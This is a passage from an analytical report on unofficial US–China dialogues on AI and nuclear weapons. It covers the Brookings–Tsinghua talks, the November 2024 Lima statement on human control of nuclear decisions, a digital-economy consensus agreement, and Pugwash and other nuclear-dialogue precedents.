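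Former officials' access depends on who is in power. Kahl's old colleagues ran the Pentagon and the White House until January 2025, when nearly all the political appointees among them left. Some participants in US–China Track 2 dialogues find the Trump administration less engaged than its predecessors, according to KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI*, an NPR report from September 2026. Former officials may also hope to return to office, which could make them careful about what they say. If they do return, they take the dialogue's ideas into government.

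The line between former and serving officials is also less clear on the Chinese side. A researcher at a state think tank holds no policymaking post, but the state employs him and may expect him to report back. He could have a more direct channel to the government than Kahl does, but with less of the independence that makes Track 2 attractive. Outsiders can see little of how that channel works, and the American participants may not see much more.

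### Memos, war games and glossaries

Meserole said the teams agreed at the start to stay out of public view, and published nothing about the dialogue for the first few years. Before the early rounds, each side circulated memos setting out its understanding of a topic. He thought the most useful memos described how AI systems fail. If American planners believe that China doesn't understand the dangers of an unreliable weapon and will deploy it, they have a reason to rush their own. A memo showing that the Chinese experts know about the same failures weakens that reason, although it can't show that the Chinese military shares their caution.

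The teams also used scenarios to get away from prepared positions. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, who designed many of them, started with simple hypothetical cases and moved on to war games in which Chinese and American participants played on the same team. She wrote accidents that either country could have caused, so nobody had to defend their country's record. The first attempt already included AI and the use of nuclear weapons. Sometimes the Chinese team wrote the scenarios, and Schneider found that each side's choices revealed which dangers worried it most.

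The main public product is a pair of glossaries. The two teams found that they used words such as "autonomy" differently. By early 2024 they had proposed over 100 terms between them and agreed on the meaning of 25. Xiao was encouraged by the example of the five recognised nuclear powers, which published a glossary of nuclear terms in 2022 after ten years of work.

Each team publishes its own definitions. The American list, Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), draws on government documents where it can, but carries a notice that none of its definitions is official. Some are quite exact, such as that of "catastrophic risk", which is the risk of an event that would permanently harm at least 20% of a nation's population or make at least half of its infrastructure or livable environment immediately unusable. The Chinese team doesn't have to accept that threshold, and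 a reader can compare the two lists to see where the countries differ. Separate lists avoid a dispute over common wording, but they don't commit either side to anything.

The dialogue's subject has moved closer to that of IDAIS. The early rounds concentrated on AI-enabled weapons, while the three rounds from February 2025 to February 2026 dealt largely with levels of AI risk, loss of control and misuse by non-state actors. Xiao conceded at the January 2025 event that tension between the governments had limited what the teams achieved, and that new sanctions made it harder to meet. Hass called progress "jagged", with some rounds that seemed to make no progress and others that advanced several steps at once. Nearly everything known about the dialogue comes from people who run it or take part in it, such as Xiao and Hass. They are probably reliable on how the meetings work but have an interest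 in showing that the meetings matter.

### The nuclear statement of November 2024

The best case that the dialogue influenced government policy is the agreement Biden and Xi reached in Lima in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement covers only that decision, so both countries can still use AI elsewhere in their nuclear forces. In a reply printed with Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Kahl has since proposed adding a mutual pledge not to use AI to interfere with the other side's nuclear command systems.

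The Brookings and Tsinghua teams had already agreed on the same principle, that humans must be responsible for the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Brookings published this common understanding in its commentary on the dialogue in April 2024, seven months before Lima and shortly before the two governments held their first official talks on AI, in Geneva in May.

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, has taken part in Track 2 talks on military AI since about 2020. He told NPR that the Lima agreement "was only possible by years of quiet dialogue" at the Track 2 level on the same topic. This strong claim implies that the leaders would not have agreed without those talks. But Shanahan had left government four years before Lima, so although he could know first-hand what the experts discussed, he would have had to rely on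 others to learn how the leaders' staff arrived at the text.

Other people close to the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue describe its role differently. Kahl said at the January 2025 event that the teams were proud that the presidents had "endorsed this principle", but did not say that the teams had caused the endorsement. Forrest, whose foundation pays for the meetings, seemed to trace the agreement to the publication of the glossary. The principle can't have come from the glossary, because the teams had agreed on human control of nuclear decisions by April 2024 and published their first glossary that August.

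The American government may have needed little persuading. A Pentagon directive first issued in 2012 requires designers of autonomous weapons to let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It would have been odd for the same department to want less human judgment over nuclear weapons. If Track 2 made a difference, it was probably mostly by persuading Chinese officials that the principle was harmless or that the Americans meant it.

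The official talks in Geneva are a rival explanation for the Lima consensus. In Xiao, Sun and colleagues' *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), Sun Chenghao, a CISS fellow who takes part in the dialogue, describes the Geneva meeting and the Lima consensus as successive steps in cooperation between the governments, but he doesn't claim that the first led to the second. Hass called the Geneva talks "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda. If he is right, the talks are unlikely to have settled the matter, but they could still have put the question to Chinese officials, who then had six months to consider it before the summit. Hass also helps run the unofficial channel, so he isn't a neutral judge of the official one.

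A third possibility is that the summit itself produced the agreement. Biden had two months left in office, and both governments had reason to want something to announce. A promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons would barely constrain either government if neither plans to hand them over to a machine. By April 2024 the two teams had also agreed that AI-enabled weapons should operate under appropriate human control and comply with the laws of war, including the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants. A joint commitment on those points would have restrained weapons that both militaries are developing and, consistent with this explanation, the presidents are not known to have made one.

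Several kinds of evidence would help to separate these explanations:

- A Chinese government paper from before May 2024 that recommends the principle and cites a CISS report would strongly support Shanahan.
- A record of American officials proposing it in Geneva and the Chinese refusing would show that Track 2 had not yet persuaded Beijing. What changed Chinese minds between May and November would then be the thing to find out.
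- If Chinese negotiators first agreed in the last weeks before Lima, the need for a result at the summit becomes the likeliest cause, although years of unofficial talks could have made a quick agreement easier.

The papers may stay closed for decades, but interviewers could much sooner question the few people who negotiated the text. So far, the record shows that experts agreed on the principle first and that both governments had ways of hearing about it, but not that the experts changed what the leaders said.

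### A meeting in Thailand and the leaders' agenda

At about the same time as the Geneva talks, American and Chinese experts met in Thailand for another Track 2 dialogue on military AI. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* draws on interviews with Shanahan and a former senior American official who asked not to be named. The Brookings–Tsinghua teams held their ninth round in February 2024 and their tenth in June, so the Thailand meeting must have belonged to a different series. Shanahan credits Track 2 with the nuclear statement, and he may well mean this series as much as the one Brookings runs.

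The Thailand group also used imaginary countries. In one exercise, a weapon from "Green-Land" hits a plane from "Blue-Land" and kills the pilot, and Green-Land has to show that an algorithm made a mistake. The participants soon saw that neither the United States nor China would believe such an explanation from the other unless both had worked on safety standards beforehand. According to the former official, this persuaded the Chinese participants to go beyond general principles. The group then drafted guidelines for testing military AI, with a procedure for investigating accidents.

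The talks could be blunt. In a discussion of acceptable error rates, the former official recalled, someone he described as "a Chinese official" suggested a safety level of 75%. When the Americans objected to a 25% risk of an accident, the man asked whether an accident would mean one dead American. He may have been joking. If he was a serving official, the meeting was Track 1.5, and having an official there did not keep the discussion polite.

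One participant, speaking anonymously, said that without Track 2 dialogues AI "probably wouldn't have been" among the seven results of the November 2023 summit between Biden and Xi. The participant said the subject was so complicated that officials on both sides had to become comfortable with it before they would recommend it to their leaders.

The mechanism is believable. An adviser who puts a new topic before a president will be blamed if the other side refuses to discuss it, and years of unofficial talks suggest that it won't. But by November 2023 ChatGPT was almost a year old and both governments had just attended the British AI Safety Summit, so the presidents would probably have heard about AI from their staff anyway. Track 2 may have affected how soon the two governments agreed to official talks more than whether they did. The claim also comes from an unnamed person with a stake in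 the format, and it is only about getting AI onto an agenda. Hass found the official talks that followed badly prepared.

### How governments can use a dialogue they do not attend

At the same summit, in November 2023, Biden and Xi also agreed to restore talks between their militaries, which China had cut off after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022. Sarah Beran, who was the top China official on Biden's National Security Council at the time, is a better-placed witness to this result. She told NPR that "we floated some ideas in Track Two dialogues" about how the military talks might resume, at what level and on what topics. American officials then took the ideas back into formal channels and negotiated.

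Beran's account is stronger evidence than Shanahan's, because she was in the government that used the dialogues and describes the steps in order. But she now has an interest in the format, as the incoming president of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which runs several Track 2 dialogues. Her example also differs from transfer in the usual sense, because the ideas seem to have started with officials, who used the dialogues to find out how China might react. It therefore doesn't show that governments would adopt a proposal that started with scientists.

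Beran's "we" leaves it unclear whether serving officials raised the ideas in person or asked participants to do it for them. If officials attended, the meetings were Track 1.5, whatever the organisers called them. But a government can do a lot without sending officials. The American participants in the Thailand meeting met Pentagon officials from the policy and emerging technology offices before the trip, and planned to meet them again afterwards. One of those at the Thailand meeting, a former official, made the remark about debriefing old colleagues "over a beer" that Founders Pledge quotes. The same person expected intelligence officers to collect information at every meeting, and didn't mind, because a report through Chinese intelligence would reach Beijing faster. The Brookings–Tsinghua convenors have also briefed officials openly. In September 2025 Xiao and Edelman presented their work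 in New York to an audience that included American and British government representatives, according to CISS (2025).

A government that sends no serving officials has to rely on former officials' memory of the meeting, and it can't ask follow-up questions while the other side is still in the room. The Chinese participants have to guess whether a former official who says that Washington might consider something is passing on a message or exaggerating his access. A serving official would leave less doubt but would also find it harder to disown the idea later.

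Using a dialogue in this way may also make it less frank, because participants who know of the practice will treat a former official's remarks as possible signals, much as they would a serving official's. A convenor who wants both open discussion and a channel for governments may have to tell the group when someone is passing on an official idea.

The channel also needs governments that want to use it. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who takes part in a Track 2 dialogue on economics and AI, told NPR that such talks require some support from both governments. He said the talks can buy time and prepare for new engagement but cannot replace political leadership.

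### Talking without a public consensus

Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology at Johns Hopkins University and the think tank New America, joined several Track 2 discussions on AI in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026. She told NPR that participants could speak more candidly about sensitive issues and "don't feel the need to come to any consensus that would become public".

Her remark suggests that a convenor's decision to publish a joint text may affect candour as much as the decision to invite officials. Participants who know the group must sign a statement at the end have a reason to hold back during the meeting, because if they admit that a demand is reasonable, others will expect to see it in the text they sign. The group also has to spend part of its time on wording. An all-scientist meeting that ends in a statement could therefore be more guarded than a meeting with two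 silent officials and nothing to sign. Sacks was describing her own experience and did not compare different kinds of meetings, so this remains a hypothesis.

A dialogue can keep its discussions private and still publish a text. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations and the China-U.S. Green Fund brought former officials and other experts to Beijing in October 2025 for off-the-record discussions, and still published recommendations in the National Committee's *Consensus Agreement* (2025). The agreement doesn't show whether the participants would have spoken more freely without it. A convenor could reduce the pressure of publication by deciding only at the end whether to publish, or by letting each side publish its own account, as the Brookings and Tsinghua teams do.

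Publishing less makes influence harder to prove. An IDAIS statement has a date and a list of names, and a researcher can look for its proposals in later laws. For the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, the April 2024 commentary is the main public evidence that the experts agreed on the nuclear principle before their presidents did. If the teams had not published it, the only support for Shanahan's claim would be the participants' own accounts.

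## Two US–China policy dialogues, one with serving officials and one without

Chinese officials and prominent Americans have met in the China–US Track 1.5 Dialogue since 2023, but public accounts of it do little more than list AI among the topics. The October 2025 agreement from the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' Track 2 dialogue on the digital economy contains six recommendations on AI. Because the two dialogues also differ in their agendas and in who writes the public account, this contrast gives only limited support to the claim that officials make texts vaguer.

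### Who attends the Track 1.5 Dialogue

The convenors are the International Department of the Communist Party of China's Central Committee, which manages the party's relations with foreign parties and organisations, and the New York-based Asia Society. They held the first session online in October 2023. Cai reports in *Chinese Communist Party's diplomatic arm in 'candid and constructive' meeting* that the state news agency Xinhua called it "candid and constructive" without elaborating. About 30 people attended the second session, in Beijing in June 2024, and about 40 attended the third, also in Beijing, on 25 August 2026.

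Chinese officials run the meeting as well as attend it. Liu Haixing, who heads the International Department, gave the main speech at the third session. Officials from Chinese government departments and local governments took part alongside academics, according to Global Times' *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing* (2026). Liu's post is in the party rather than the government, but the difference hardly matters here because the party directs the government.

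It is less clear whether any serving American official took part. Global Times, a state-run newspaper, mentions "government officials, scholars and business representatives from both countries" in its opening sentence, but every official it then describes is Chinese. It says the Americans came from strategic and business circles and names only one of them, John Thornton, co-chair of the Asia Society's board. UDN's *中美1.5軌對話 中共喊恪守不衝突不對抗底線*, a Taiwanese report, adds two former officials: Kevin Rudd, the society's president and a former prime minister of Australia, and Liu Jieyi, who once ran China's Taiwan Affairs Office.

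The convenors also met in New York in January 2024, and the Asia Society (2024) mentioned party and government officials only in the Chinese delegation. Probably only the Chinese government sent officials to these meetings. An American official may have attended on condition that nobody disclosed it, but the Chinese hosts would have had good reason to publicise an American official's attendance.

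Other Track 1.5 dialogues have included officials from both countries. USIP took part in one on avoiding crises, which included a group of Pentagon and State Department officials. A dialogue for young Chinese and American diplomats met 12 times between 2007 and 2019 with support from both foreign ministries, according to IIS Fudan, the Shanghai institute whose dean helped start the dialogue.

If Chinese officials attend but US officials don't, the Chinese government hears the discussion firsthand, while the US government has to rely on what Thornton or Rudd passes on. If the officials' presence makes anyone less candid, it should mainly be the Chinese participants, who have to speak in front of a senior party official.

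The format does give the American participants access to China's leaders. The day before the third session, they met Wang Huning, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's highest decision-making body. Thornton and his delegation also met Ma Zhaoxu, a deputy foreign minister, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Deputy Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Meets with Co-Chair of Board of Trustees* (2026).

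### What the public accounts say about AI

Xinhua's *The second China-U.S. Track 1.5 Dialogue calls for stable relations through cooperation* (June 2024) lists AI with the economy, trade, climate change and health as areas in which the two sides "should also deepen cooperation". Newsgd's *China, U.S. hold third Track 1.5 Dialogue in Beijing* has a similar list, which includes healthcare, AI and food security. Neither article specifies a danger from AI, a kind of AI system or a next step.

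The International Department's press release suggests that the American side wanted AI on the list. Lianhe Zaobao's *中美举行1.5轨对话 围绕新时代中美务实合作交流* (2026), a Singaporean newspaper report, summarises the release speaker by speaker. Liu called for cooperation in trade, health, agriculture, tourism, cultural exchange, law enforcement and ties between localities. AI appears only among the fields that Thornton and the other Americans listed. Newsgd's shorter account attributes the call for cooperation on AI to "representatives", without saying that they were American.

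In their meeting with Wang, the Americans also spoke of the need to guard against risks such as those from AI, according to Xinhua's *Wang Huning meets US delegates attending third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue* (2026). Xinhua's summary of Wang's remarks doesn't mention AI, but he may still have discussed it, since these summaries are only a few sentences long.

Even the evidence that the third session discussed AI is weak. A later Global Times article says it did, citing the state broadcaster CCTV, but Global Times' earlier *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing focuses on political trust* cites CCTV as reporting that participants "will hold discussions" on AI. The later article may therefore describe the agenda rather than the conversation. CCTV also credited previous sessions with "a range of concrete proposals", but neither Global Times article identifies one.

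The official descriptions of the mood are no more informative, and don't show whether the participants argued for hours about loss of control or read out speeches. Chinese accounts called both the second and third sessions "candid, in-depth and constructive". Anews' *China, US hold political dialogue as Xi set to host Trump* (2026) reports that Xinhua used the same words for a different meeting with Americans in November 2026, at which Liu Haixing also spoke.

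Chinese scholars disagree somewhat about what the dialogue is for. Zhang Tengjun of the China Institute of International Studies said it lets policymakers "convey authoritative information" in an unofficial setting (Zhou (2024), in *Urgent, key issues discussed in Dialogue*). On this view, the government sends messages to influential Americans. This is the reverse of transfer and requires no detailed joint text. Wang Yiwei of Renmin University told Global Times that participants can also take feasible proposals to decision-making departments.

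### What the digital economy dialogue recommended

The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, an American non-profit organisation, started its dialogue on the digital economy with a Chinese cybersecurity forum in 2019. Its partner since 2022 has been the China-U.S. Green Fund, a private equity fund. AI became prominent only gradually. In the fifth round, held online in December 2022 and February 2023, participants agreed on principles for data, financial services and semiconductors, according to Beijing Review (2023). By the sixth round, held in Suzhou in December 2023, AI was among the topics, according to the National Committee.

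The eighth round lasted from 28 to 31 October 2025. The delegates' recommendations on AI appear in the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement*:

| What the two countries should do | How outsiders could tell that they had done it |
|---|---|
| Agree on norms for advanced AI, for example that neither will launch cyberattacks on the other's AI data centres or critical infrastructure | The governments publish a pledge, although violations might be hard to trace |
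| Support global AI summits and a minimal governance framework, and promote red lines at the United Nations and elsewhere | They make a joint proposal, whose content the delegates left open |
| Start talks on AI safety and security, with a focus on compatible testing methods | The talks begin |
| Start possible joint research on AI in areas such as healthcare and green technology | They fund or approve a project |
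| Set up a high-level dialogue on loss of control among leading laboratories and AI safety experts | The dialogue meets |
| Start talks on training data, including copyright and synthetic data | The talks begin |

The most specific of these recommendations is a ban on cyberattacks against AI data centres, which would not limit what anyone builds in them. The delegates endorsed red lines without proposing any, and half of their recommendations ask for new talks. They set no deadlines or capability thresholds and did not say what developers would have to do. The IDAIS scientists in Venice had gone much further on what developers must do, so excluding officials evidently doesn't guarantee a detailed text.

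The delegates explained why they wanted talks on testing. The Chinese word 安全 can mean either safety or security, and they found that it didn't quite match what Americans mean by "AI security". They thought compatible ways of evaluating AI systems were a more realistic near-term goal than uniform standards. This is useful guidance for a negotiator, though it doesn't include a specific test.

They addressed the recommendations to their "respective governments", and most of the items to "both countries". They didn't assign any of the AI proposals to a ministry or agency, so an American official could reasonably assume that the talks on testing were another department's job. A serving official at the dialogue could have told them which department was responsible.

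The proposed dialogue on loss of control would be between laboratories and safety experts and would not be "subject to bilateral pressures". This group of policy experts apparently wanted to protect the most technical subject from the two governments' quarrels. But they also wanted the two countries to set up the dialogue, which would give both governments a chance to choose or approve its members.

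### Criticism that an official could hardly sign

The absence of officials probably affected what the delegates wrote about their own governments more than it affected the recommendations on AI. They called official contacts on the digital economy "inadequate, inconsistent, and politically constrained". They wrote that governments may not always understand the supply chains they interfere with, and that a "tough stance" had disrupted normal business. The Chinese side acknowledged that China could lose market share because of its retaliatory controls on rare earths.

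The delegates also asked for a procedure to remove companies from export-control lists. A serving US Commerce Department official could hardly have signed that without appearing to reject the department's policy. A cautious official could, however, have signed most of the AI recommendations with few cuts.

The criticism had limits. Like Beijing, Chinese participants described their country's rare-earth controls as a reciprocal response to American chip restrictions. The drafters attributed this view to them rather than presenting it as a shared conclusion.

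Neither delegation list shows anyone holding a government post. Dennis Blair, a retired admiral and former US director of national intelligence, led the eight Americans, who included investors, a Stanford researcher and executives from an insurer and a technology trade association. The Chinese delegation was at least twice as large, although the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations describes the dialogue's participants as evenly divided. Most of the Chinese delegates came from universities, industry associations and companies. One was Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, who also helps run the dialogue with Brookings.

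Officials could still have influenced the text. In the agreement, the delegates mention a deal over the video app TikTok that came after the dialogue, so somebody was still editing the text after the meeting. A delegate could have shown a draft to a ministry. There is no sign that anyone did, but a convenor who wants to keep the state from vetting the text has to protect the drafting after the meeting as well as the discussion during it.

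Beijing Review, a Chinese state magazine, described a consensus agreement from these talks as "a practical tool" that relevant agencies on both sides receive. The magazine gave no example of a decision that followed, and the agreement's effect on policy is unknown.

### Whether officials explain the difference

The participants in the Track 1.5 Dialogue have not published a consensus statement, so the comparison is between a host's press summaries and a text that the digital economy delegates negotiated. A two-paragraph press summary of those delegates' four days might also have mentioned AI as one item in a list.

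The agendas also differed. The third Track 1.5 session covered the whole US–China relationship in one day, while the digital economy delegates concentrated on semiconductors, AI, wireless networks and official contacts in those areas. Specialists with more time would probably have produced more detail even with an official present. The meetings were also ten months apart. Between them, in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to build a relationship of "constructive strategic stability", which the third session's organisers adopted as its theme.

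The convenors' aims may explain both why officials attended and why the text lacks detail. A convenor who wants detailed recommendations invites specialists, while one who wants to meet a member of the Politburo Standing Committee works with the party. If the aims do explain both, replacing the officials with professors would not by itself have produced a better text.

The two dialogues do weakly support a related claim, that officials discourage groups from publishing at all. After three sessions and the meeting in New York, the Track 1.5 Dialogue has produced only short official accounts. But the convenors may never have intended to publish more. A fairer test would have one group meet twice on the same subject, once with officials and once without, and draft a statement each time.

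### Lessons for meetings of scientists

In both dialogues, most participants whose posts are publicly known work in policy, business or the social sciences, so neither is a meeting of scientists. Some of the Chinese delegates to the digital economy dialogue do have technical posts, such as the dean of Peking University's school of integrated circuits. The participants' backgrounds may explain some of the vagueness about AI. People who don't test AI systems for a living can ask for compatible testing methods but may not know which tests to propose. Computer scientists could propose some whether or not officials were present.

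Control over the public account matters just as much at a meeting of scientists. If a government or party body co-hosts the meeting and issues the only detailed summary, its press office decides which remarks the public reads and who is named as having made them. A convenor who includes officials can agree with them beforehand that the scientists alone will write and sign the statement, so that the host can't replace it with a list of topics.

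The digital economy delegates suggested starting with Track 2 talks and using them as the basis for Track 1.5 and then Track 1. They also wanted governments to put more technical experts on their own delegations, so that scientists could take part in official talks without officials having to join the scientists' meetings.

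## Two nuclear dialogues, one without officials and one with them

Little is publicly known about what governments took from the AI dialogues, but two older dialogues on nuclear weapons are better documented. The Pugwash Conferences have brought scientists together as private individuals since 1957, and historians have read the Soviet group's internal papers from the early years. A US–China nuclear dialogue included serving officials and military officers from 2004 to 2019, and two participants later reviewed it. In both, candour depended heavily on what governments allowed their people to say. Keeping officials out did little to help the Soviet scientists speak freely, and Chinese participants became more open over several years with officials present.

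### Private persons with party instructions

Pugwash grew out of a 1955 manifesto by Albert Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell on the danger of nuclear war. Twenty-two scientists attended the first conference, in the Canadian village of Pugwash in July 1957. According to Scientific Russia, a Russian science news site, organisers invite each participant personally, and nobody claims to represent a country. The publisher of a Pugwash volume that includes the chapter *Verifying START* says such meetings are unusually candid and flexible. This claim is advertising, and the Soviet papers show that a personal invitation could guarantee little.

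Fabian Lüscher used those papers for his chapter in Kraft and Sachse's *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy* (2020). The Soviet Communist Party's leadership approved all four members of the first Soviet delegation. Its head, the chemist Aleksandr Topchiev, was a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences and a party member since 1932. Vladimir Pavlichenko came as Topchiev's translator and aide, and also monitored the meeting for the KGB, the Soviet security service. Scientific Russia mentions only Pavlichenko's title at the Academy. A convenor who excludes officials has to rely on the jobs people disclose, which may leave out work like Pavlichenko's for the KGB.

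Pugwash didn't always keep known officials out, either. The Soviet delegation to its Moscow conference in late 1960 included Vasilii Emel'ianov, who chaired the state committee on atomic energy. By the definitions used here, that conference was Track 1.5.

Before each conference the Soviet scientists received written directives. The directives for the second conference, at Lac Beauport in Canada in 1958, ran to twelve pages and covered almost every eventuality. The delegates were to press for an end to nuclear tests, remind everyone of Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union had launched six months earlier, and say that radiation from weapons was dangerous but that peaceful nuclear installations were not. For the next conference, in Austria, they were also instructed to condemn American and British military operations in the Middle East.

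Western participants had no such instructions. Victor Weisskopf, an American physicist who attended, recalled that Soviet delegates always spoke for their government's positions while Western scientists gave their own views. He thought this was mostly an advantage because it meant the Soviet delegates could reach their country's policymakers. Guest and colleagues cite this imbalance as a precedent for AI safety dialogues in which Chinese participants have closer government ties than American participants do.

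Western governments could vet participants more crudely, by refusing them visas. In 1958 American officials delayed the French scientist Michel Magat's visa so long that he missed a radiation conference in Vermont. He suspected his pacifist activities were the reason and asked the American Pugwash organisers whether they should hold international meetings in the United States at all.

### What the Soviet scientists could say

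Topchiev was careful even in very small meetings with no officials present. In October 1956 he met Russell and the British physicist Cecil Powell in a Welsh village to plan the first conference. Russell asked what he thought of the uprising in Hungary, which had begun two days before. Topchiev answered that he could hardly give an accurate account, because he had no Soviet newspapers and the English ones contradicted each other. This exchange comes from Topchiev's own report to Moscow, so he may have said more than he wrote down.

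The conferences' public statements don't reliably show how people talked. The statement from Moscow in 1960 described "a cordial and constructive atmosphere", but the Soviet delegation told its superiors that the Americans had made accusations from the start. Lüscher points out that Soviet scientists had to show they had defended the party line, which gave them a reason to play up the quarrels. The signatories of the public statement had a reason to play them down. Lüscher also found little evidence about the informal conversations, where participants may have been franker.

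The organisers limited what the texts could say. According to Topchiev, Russell wanted unanimous resolutions, so he meant to keep disputed political questions off the agenda. Requiring unanimity weakens a consensus statement in much the same way as an official's objection would, because one reluctant participant can get a sentence removed.

### What reached each government

Soviet scientists' closeness to their government restricted them, but it also let their reports reach the leadership quickly. At the Lac Beauport conference, the Hungarian-born physicist Leo Szilárd suggested that ten to fifteen American and Soviet scientists should hold unofficial talks on disarmament. Topchiev took the idea to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, with the support of the minister responsible for nuclear weapons and the scientific head of the nuclear programme. The party leadership agreed on 17 June 1958,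 about ten weeks after the conference. But the scientists did not hold the first of these talks until late 1960, after the Moscow conference. Their meetings became a regular Soviet–American study group on disarmament.

When a single person relays a message, he can also influence how officials understand it. In September 1959 Szilárd sent Khrushchev a paper through Topchiev, who added his own summary. Topchiev told the party leadership that Szilárd was in effect calling for nuclear weapons to be legalised and for "a cynical price list of cities" that the two sides could destroy. He advised against publishing the paper, because the Soviet press would have had to attack Szilárd, who was a useful contact. An official who had heard Szilárd in person could have judged whether the summary was fair.

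Soviet leaders also used Pugwash to promote policies they already had. After the first conference, Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko argued that the growing movement of scientists against nuclear tests could support Soviet demands. The party ordered a press campaign, and 198 Soviet scientists signed a statement backing the government's proposal to halt tests without inspections. In early September 1957, more than 2,000 scientists and scholars attended a meeting in Moscow where a Nobel laureate declared that the government and Soviet scientists held the same view of nuclear weapons. The conference participants could not control any of this. Similarly, a government can quote a statement from an AI dialogue to support a position it held before the scientists met.

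In the United States, ideas from the meetings reached the government through people who advised the president or soon would. Jerome Wiesner, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was on President Eisenhower's science advisory committee when he went to Lac Beauport. On his return he told the committee and the president that a test ban would not endanger the country. In the Russian Peace and Democracy interview *Ruth Adams (Pugwash), 1995* (1995), Adams recalled that several people about to join the Kennedy administration, including Wiesner, attended the Moscow conference. He reported to the State Department afterwards and became Kennedy's science adviser.

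Wiesner wrote in 1987 that his Pugwash contacts had been "very important to me in my effort to achieve a nuclear test-ban". He was judging his own work, and he doesn't say how the 1963 treaty would have differed without them. But his career shows that a scientist can take what he learned at a dialogue into government weeks later, though this depends heavily on who wins an election.

### When distance from government hurt

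Pugwash had weaker support in Washington before and after Kennedy's presidency. In March 1960 Eugene Rabinowitch, who led the American group, tried to interest Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, who replied that he was "not at all sure about the value of these conferences".

In 1961 a Senate subcommittee under Thomas Dodd published a report that portrayed the American participants as unwitting tools of Soviet propaganda. The report did little damage while Kennedy was president and participants such as Wiesner worked for him. But during the Senate hearings on the test ban treaty in 1963, conservative senators revived the attack, accusing the Soviet scientists in Moscow of lying to Wiesner while planning further tests.

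Paul Rubinson argues in his chapter in Kraft and Sachse that such accusations encouraged President Johnson to cut his administration's ties with Pugwash scientists. The American group then found it harder to influence nuclear policy or learn what the government was planning. Rubinson also blames a constant shortage of money and Johnson's general hostility toward scientists, so the lack of official standing is only part of the explanation. Pugwash also opposed the Vietnam War, while the president's science advisers did research related to it.

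An official at the conferences might have vouched for the participants. But some critics on the European left suspected Pugwash of working for the American government, and its American members spent more time discussing a false charge that the CIA controlled them than the charge that they had communist sympathies. An American official's presence would have made that suspicion worse. The group would have lost some trust whether or not it included officials.

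Soviet scientists also had to keep persuading their superiors that Pugwash was worthwhile. In September 1972 Mikhail Millionshchikov, the head of the Soviet group, wrote a report to justify continued government support, according to a review by ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security.

Funding was a further difficulty. Cyrus Eaton, a wealthy Canadian-born industrialist, paid for the first conference and several others. He was openly friendly with Khrushchev and received the Soviet Union's Lenin Peace Prize in 1960. That September he told the press that "his" conference would meet in Moscow because the State Department would not admit physicists from communist China. Sachse, one of the book's editors, writes that the strongest reaction came from the three Americans on the Pugwash committee rather than from Washington.

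They had reason to be angry, because Eaton had presented the conference as his own and its location as a rebuke to their government. The Soviet papers suggest a different reason for meeting in Moscow. Topchiev had proposed meeting there to the party leadership eleven months earlier, calling it "politically advantageous for us". Dodd later used the group's connection with Eaton against it in his report, and the group's leaders tried to distance themselves from Eaton.

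Zaidi gives a more favorable account of Eaton in *The Pugwash scientists' conferences, Cyrus Eaton and the clash of internationalisms, 1954–1961*. He argues that Eaton was genuinely committed to peace, and that Eaton and the scientists were competing for influence over the conferences. Eaton may well have been sincere, but that would not have protected the participants from suspicion. Even a dialogue without officials has to consider who funds it. The Safe AI Forum evidently does, since it refuses money from corporate AI laboratories.

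### Officials speaking for themselves

The American government started the US–China Strategic Nuclear Dynamics Dialogue in 2004 because it knew little about Chinese nuclear thinking and had no official talks on the subject. Think-tank experts and retired officers met with serving officials and active-duty officers, who attended in a private capacity. The Pacific Forum, a research institute in Honolulu, ran the dialogue for most of its existence, and the meetings usually alternated between Hawaii and Beijing.

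The main review of the dialogue is *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China* (Santoro and Gromoll, 2020). David Santoro helped organise the dialogue, and Robert Gromoll, a former State Department official, attended many rounds. A Pentagon agency paid for nearly all of the dialogue and sponsored the review. The reviewers therefore had reasons to judge the dialogue favourably, but they report plainly that it failed in its main aim.

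Both governments shaped the meetings beforehand. The Chinese partners were two institutes affiliated with the army and the foreign ministry, and the Chinese side at first vetoed any discussion of how a crisis might escalate. The American organisers consulted the State and Defense departments about timing, substance and the messages Washington wanted to send.

At the start of each meeting, the organisers reminded participants that they were speaking in a private capacity and that nobody should quote them by name. American officials repeated this before presenting their papers. According to Santoro and Gromoll, nobody took these reminders as permission to say anything they liked.

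In the early rounds, the Chinese participants read out stilted talking points. It took roughly three to five years for the two sides to trust each other enough to go beyond them. After that, Chinese participants would mention that a subject was under review in Beijing and occasionally describe policy debates at the highest level. From the late 2000s, they also disagreed with one another in front of the Americans. Small groups and exercises with imaginary countries got the Chinese participants to talk more.

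Participation changed most visibly among officers from the Chinese missile force. They stayed away from the first few rounds, then sat along the back wall and rarely spoke. Later they joined the table and presented papers, first retired officers and then active-duty ones. In one exchange, Chinese military officers replied "We are not idiots" to American claims that missile defences in East Asia were aimed only at North Korea.

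This is good evidence that officials don't necessarily prevent frank talk. It is weaker evidence that they encourage it, because the same people kept meeting for about a decade, and a group of professors might have spoken frankly sooner. Some of the disclosures may have been deliberate. In 2016, for example, Chinese participants said that the army had orders to work out how far the United States and Russia would have to disarm before China joined negotiations. They may have been speaking freely or delivering a message, but the American listeners could learn something either way.

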